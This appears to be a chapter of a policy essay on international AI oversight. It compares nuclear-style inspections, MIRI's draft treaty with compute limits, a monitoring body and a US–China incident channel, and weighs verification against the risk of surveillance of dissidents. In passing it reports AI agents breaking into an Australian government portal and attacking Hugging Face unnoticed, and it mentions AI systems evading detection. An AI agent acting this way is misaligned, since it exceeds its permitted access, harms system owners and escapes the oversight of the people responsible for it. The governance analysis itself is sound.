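A country that watches only its own companies, laboratories and networks will miss much of what threatens it. OpenAI's agents got into a government portal in Australia, where American regulators have no authority. A leading open model can be carried abroad on a portable drive. A customer turned away by one DNA supplier can try hundreds of others around the world, and an infected traveller can land in another country before feeling ill.

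Restraint by one country may also achieve little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone stopped developing more advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, someone elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. A similar worry about gaps in coverage led Bostrom to global governance. Proposals for closing these gaps differ greatly in how much power they give whoever runs the system.

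### Inspectors on the nuclear model

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea of an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, 2023). The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

A government first tells the International Atomic Energy Agency what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, put numbered seals on containers, install cameras and return later to check for changes. They are trying to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which the agency sets at eight kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Many countries have also agreed to let inspectors into undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice. The agency's staff see the detailed measurements, while other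 governments mostly see the conclusions. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board of 35 governments can refer it to the UN Security Council.

An AI inspectorate could count chips much as nuclear inspectors count plutonium. But a finished model, unlike plutonium, can be copied, so a country that handed one over might still have it.

The nuclear system is also least strict with the strongest countries. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises let the IAEA inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI inspectorate that gave the United States and China the same exemption would have little to inspect, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

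### MIRI's draft agreement

A draft by Scher and colleagues, who work with Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would put the United States and China in charge, as the first members of an executive council that could later admit others. The aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until developers know how to do it safely, which could take decades.

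| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training below those bans | More than 10²² operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed techniques |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in monitored data centres |

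The draft would ban new models that take 10²⁴ or more operations to train, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. The Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, finds that they generally set lower thresholds than legislation does.

The limits on training and on clusters are meant to work together. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the banned level of training in about seven hours. Sixteen chips, the most that anyone could keep without monitoring, would need about five years. But they would pass the lower threshold of 10²² operations, which requires approval, in 18 days, so a small laboratory could train without it and inspectors might never know.

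Better training methods would shorten the five years that 16 chips would need today. Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year, which is Barnett's lowest estimate. After five years of such gains, the same 16 chips could complete the training in about a week. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable.

Monitoring researchers would be the most intrusive part of the proposal for individuals because, unlike a registry of the chips an organisation owns, it would monitor named people for their skills. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to contribute to such research, and they want governments to check on them through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers.

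Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would look for hidden chips. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist and suggest working towards it, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

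### Ways to check on another country

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to discover secret training or secret data centres, and groups them by whose cooperation a monitor would need. The table instead ranks them roughly by intrusiveness, judged by how much the country has to reveal to outsiders.

| Method | What the monitor examines | How a country might cheat |
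|---|---|---|
| 1. Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake |
| 2. Customs data | Shipments of chips and components | Make chips at home, or use old ones |
| 3. Energy monitoring | Electricity reaching a site | Put the data centre inside a power station |
| 4. Financial intelligence | Large payments for AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
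| 5. Whistleblowers | What insiders choose to report | Keep the team small and secretive |
| 6. Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Fake the location |
| 7. Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses that the chip detects | Alter the chip's built-in software |
| 8. Chip factory inspections | Machines and output | Hide a production line |
| 9. Data-centre inspections | Serial numbers and activity logs | Hide hardware or doctor the logs |
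| 10. AI developer inspections | Code, training records and interviews with staff | Work through an organisation not registered as a developer |

Ordinary citizens might rank these methods differently. Interviews at an AI company affect a few hundred employees. Financial intelligence ranks much lower on the list, but it could require banks to search payments by customers who have nothing to do with AI.

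Most of the methods have precedents, some of them discouraging. Wasil and colleagues cite New START, the nuclear treaty under which Russia and the United States could each carry out 18 inspections a year. Russia blocked inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. They also cite a precedent for chip-based reporting: graphics cards that Nvidia designed to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slow down in response. By May 2022, miners had software that removed the limit completely.

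Later work relies more on the intrusive methods on the list. Scher and colleagues consider remote checks on chips immature, and would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to data centres. The cheap attack that extracted signing keys from server processors in 2025 supports their caution. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries that trust neither the chips nor the logs could switch their chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the hardware has no power. The inspectors would learn almost nothing confidential, but the owners would lose the use of their chips.

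Barnett also points out that even an honest government may be unable to prove it has no secret AI programme unless it opens its classified research sites and military data centres.

Wasil and colleagues cover only the training of models and the building of data centres, and leave detecting unauthorised use to future research. Their methods are not designed to find a rogue copy of a finished model running on a few rented machines.

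### A monitoring body without powers

Bollinger and colleagues propose an independent monitoring body that would combine clues from many contributors and publish warnings. It would not be a regulator or an emergency service. Governments, AI safety institutes, universities, campaign groups and individual investigators would all contribute. One might track chip purchases through company filings, while another collected reports of strange AI agents from developer forums.

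Bollinger and colleagues estimate that the body would need about $50 million over its first two to three years, half of what IFP would spend on sewage sequencing in a single year. They expect most of the money to come from philanthropists. They acknowledge that rich donors answer to nobody, may lose interest, and in this field come mostly from the United States, followed by Britain. The body would therefore cap the share of its funding that came from any one donor or region. Governments could contribute through international organisations, and AI companies could lend computing power or staff under strict agreements.

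No government would control the body, so none could veto its work. But the body also could not compel anyone to hand over data, and the most revealing records belong to cloud providers and AI companies. Bollinger and colleagues doubt that either group would share them voluntarily.

Bollinger and colleagues also think that a comprehensive system would track unusual financial activity and extremists who might be seeking help from AI. That would go far beyond reading company filings, because it would involve watching people. In discussing how others might misuse the body's work, they concentrate on spies and on AI systems that learn to evade detection. A member government that wanted the data for its own purposes would also be a problem.

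### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments can also warn each other. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days, until alarms at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within five months, governments agreed on a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents.

The United States and China announced something similar for AI after a summit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement called them an AI dialogue. China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording,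 according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Shi and Liu (2026), writing for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported that he said the countries were still establishing the dialogue. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds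 Remain Unclear* (2026).

In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, VOA asked specialists what might trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent like the one in the Australian portal entered a Chinese system, it would trigger an alert under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

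Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The White House has so far preferred a voluntary accord with the companies. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a hotline could not have warned anyone before then.

The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who collects | Who sees the data | Who can act | Who can refuse |
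|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | Governments declare, and inspectors check | The agency's staff, while members see conclusions | The UN Security Council | Countries that stay out or leave |
| MIRI's draft | Inspectors, police and intelligence agencies | A technical body and the member governments | Members, at first through sanctions | Countries that stay out, but they lose access to AI chips |
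| Bollinger and colleagues' body | Contributors using public sources | Contributors, governments and often the public | Nobody, since the body can only warn | Any company or government that it asks for private records |
| US–China channel | Each government in its own country | Officials of the other government | Each government in its own country | Either government, at any time |

### Why biological weapons have no inspectorate

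International law already bans biological weapons and requires countries to report outbreaks, but there are no inspectors to enforce the ban. When governments agreed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments doubted that they would work. Equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a country that destroys its stocks can grow new ones from a single vial. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

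In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant facilities and accept site visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and would expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia used this procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories, and the Council rejected its request for an inquiry.

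In a speech to the United Nations in September 2025, Trump said that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work or who would run it. In December, Annett and colleagues, writing for the US National Defense University, described possible components of such a system. They favoured searches of health and purchasing records, and also suggested software that recognises engineered organisms by unusual patterns in their genes.

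In a second essay, Annett and colleagues explain why governments might refuse. Countries may not want to send health data abroad, may suspect espionage, and may distrust software whose reasoning they cannot examine. A hostile government could also fabricate disease data to accuse a rival of breaking the convention. A country accused over a nuclear sample can ask to have it measured again, but a country accused on the basis of a classifier's output can't easily rebut it without access to the model or the training data. Annett and colleagues therefore want AI systems that explain their results and common standards for auditing them.

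Integrating public-health and defence intelligence networks, as they advise, seems likely to worsen the distrust. A health ministry would have reason to withhold outbreak data if it expected foreign intelligence officers to read it. More than a year after Trump's speech, the convention still has no verification body.

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, give a government 48 hours to assess a worrying health event after detecting it. The government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. It must always report a case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new type of human influenza. These duties apply whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate.

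The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, and the government should begin doing so within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019 its staff learned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan from a notice on a city website. They asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January. The WHO could not have sent inspectors without China's consent, and it has no power to fine a country that reports late. The regulations also do not require governments to report suspicious DNA orders, so the rules help only once people have fallen ill.

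### When a government asks about its dissidents

International bodies already receive requests of this kind. Police forces circulate wanted notices through Interpol, which forbids political use of its system. In November 2018 Thailand nevertheless arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, on a notice Bahrain had requested. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, since its rules protect refugees from the country they fled, but Thailand held him for more than two months.

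An inspectorate that only counted hardware would collect little information that a government could use to find its critics. The risk of misuse would grow as inspectors gained more access. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Inspectors who could open an AI company's customer records might take away information about millions of private individuals.

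MIRI's draft is more open to abuse because it involves tracking researchers. Barnett worries that some would move to countries that refuse to cooperate, which would undermine the limits on research. But a scientist might move to such a country to escape persecution by her government, which could then ask its treaty partners to find her by claiming that she was doing banned work. Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. A flat rule against sharing anyone's whereabouts with the country they left would protect her better, though it would also protect some researchers who were breaking the ban.

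A government might be able to read what others had submitted to the body Bollinger and colleagues propose just by joining as a contributor. It could also submit false reports about its critics. The body would be safest if it recorded what AI systems did and left out the names of the people involved.

Through the US–China channel, the Chinese government might report that a program for evading censorship had attacked its network, and ask who owned the account behind it. American officials could refuse, but they could also trade the name for an unrelated concession, and the person might never find out. Outbreak reports carry much less of this risk because the WHO needs case counts rather than names, and its regulations require confidentiality for personal health data.

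### When a major power refuses inspection

None of the four arrangements could force a major power to comply. Even a small country can defy the nuclear system if it accepts the consequences. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006. A permanent member of the Security Council could do the same and veto any action the Council proposed against it.

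MIRI's draft has the strongest penalties, but they depend on the United States and China acting together. If either refused inspection, the other would have to tolerate the refusal or confront a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day weigh the danger of a covert project elsewhere against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

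The power to demand short-notice inspections may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of a suspected site in another member country. No government did so in the treaty's first 25 years, even when some openly accused others of cheating.

If a government refused to cooperate, a body that relies on public information would lose less than one that relies on a direct channel between governments, because it could still study satellite images and company filings. The direct channel would provide no information while one side refused to talk. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

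The United States rejected a set of amendments to the International Health Regulations, which cover disease outbreaks, in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026. American hospitals will still detect outbreaks, but other countries may depend more on the US government's willingness to inform them.

### A restraint on governments, or the loss of refuge

Supporters of a common body argue that it could restrain national agencies, because its overseers would not depend on the government they were judging. Some evidence supports this. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent authority had approved it. The court had also ruled against Russia's interception system in 2015, but Russia kept the system and left the court's jurisdiction in 2022. International oversight therefore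 seems to work best on governments that already accept outside rulings against them.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their proposed treaty's system for tracking chips and researchers, but they think the present course is more dangerous. They write that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold power over it. This is a good reason for anyone who expects superintelligence soon to accept the treaty, but people who think it is distant or impossible would see little benefit to justify the monitoring.

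Opponents reply that dissidents often survive because some other country won't cooperate with their own. If every government belonged to one system, moving abroad would no longer protect them. Caplan's argument that free countries wear down tyrannies also depends on some countries not cooperating. A worldwide body would also give repressive governments a say in its rules. Russia first pushed for the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025. It provides for governments to help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime punishable by at least four years in prison. A country may, but need not, refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone for political opinions.

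Supporters and opponents of global monitoring both have a strong case, but they tend to have different systems in mind. A worldwide count of large chip clusters would leave no country where someone could secretly train a dangerous model, and it would barely affect a journalist in exile. If governments exchanged payment records and chatbot accounts, her own government could track her in any country that had joined.
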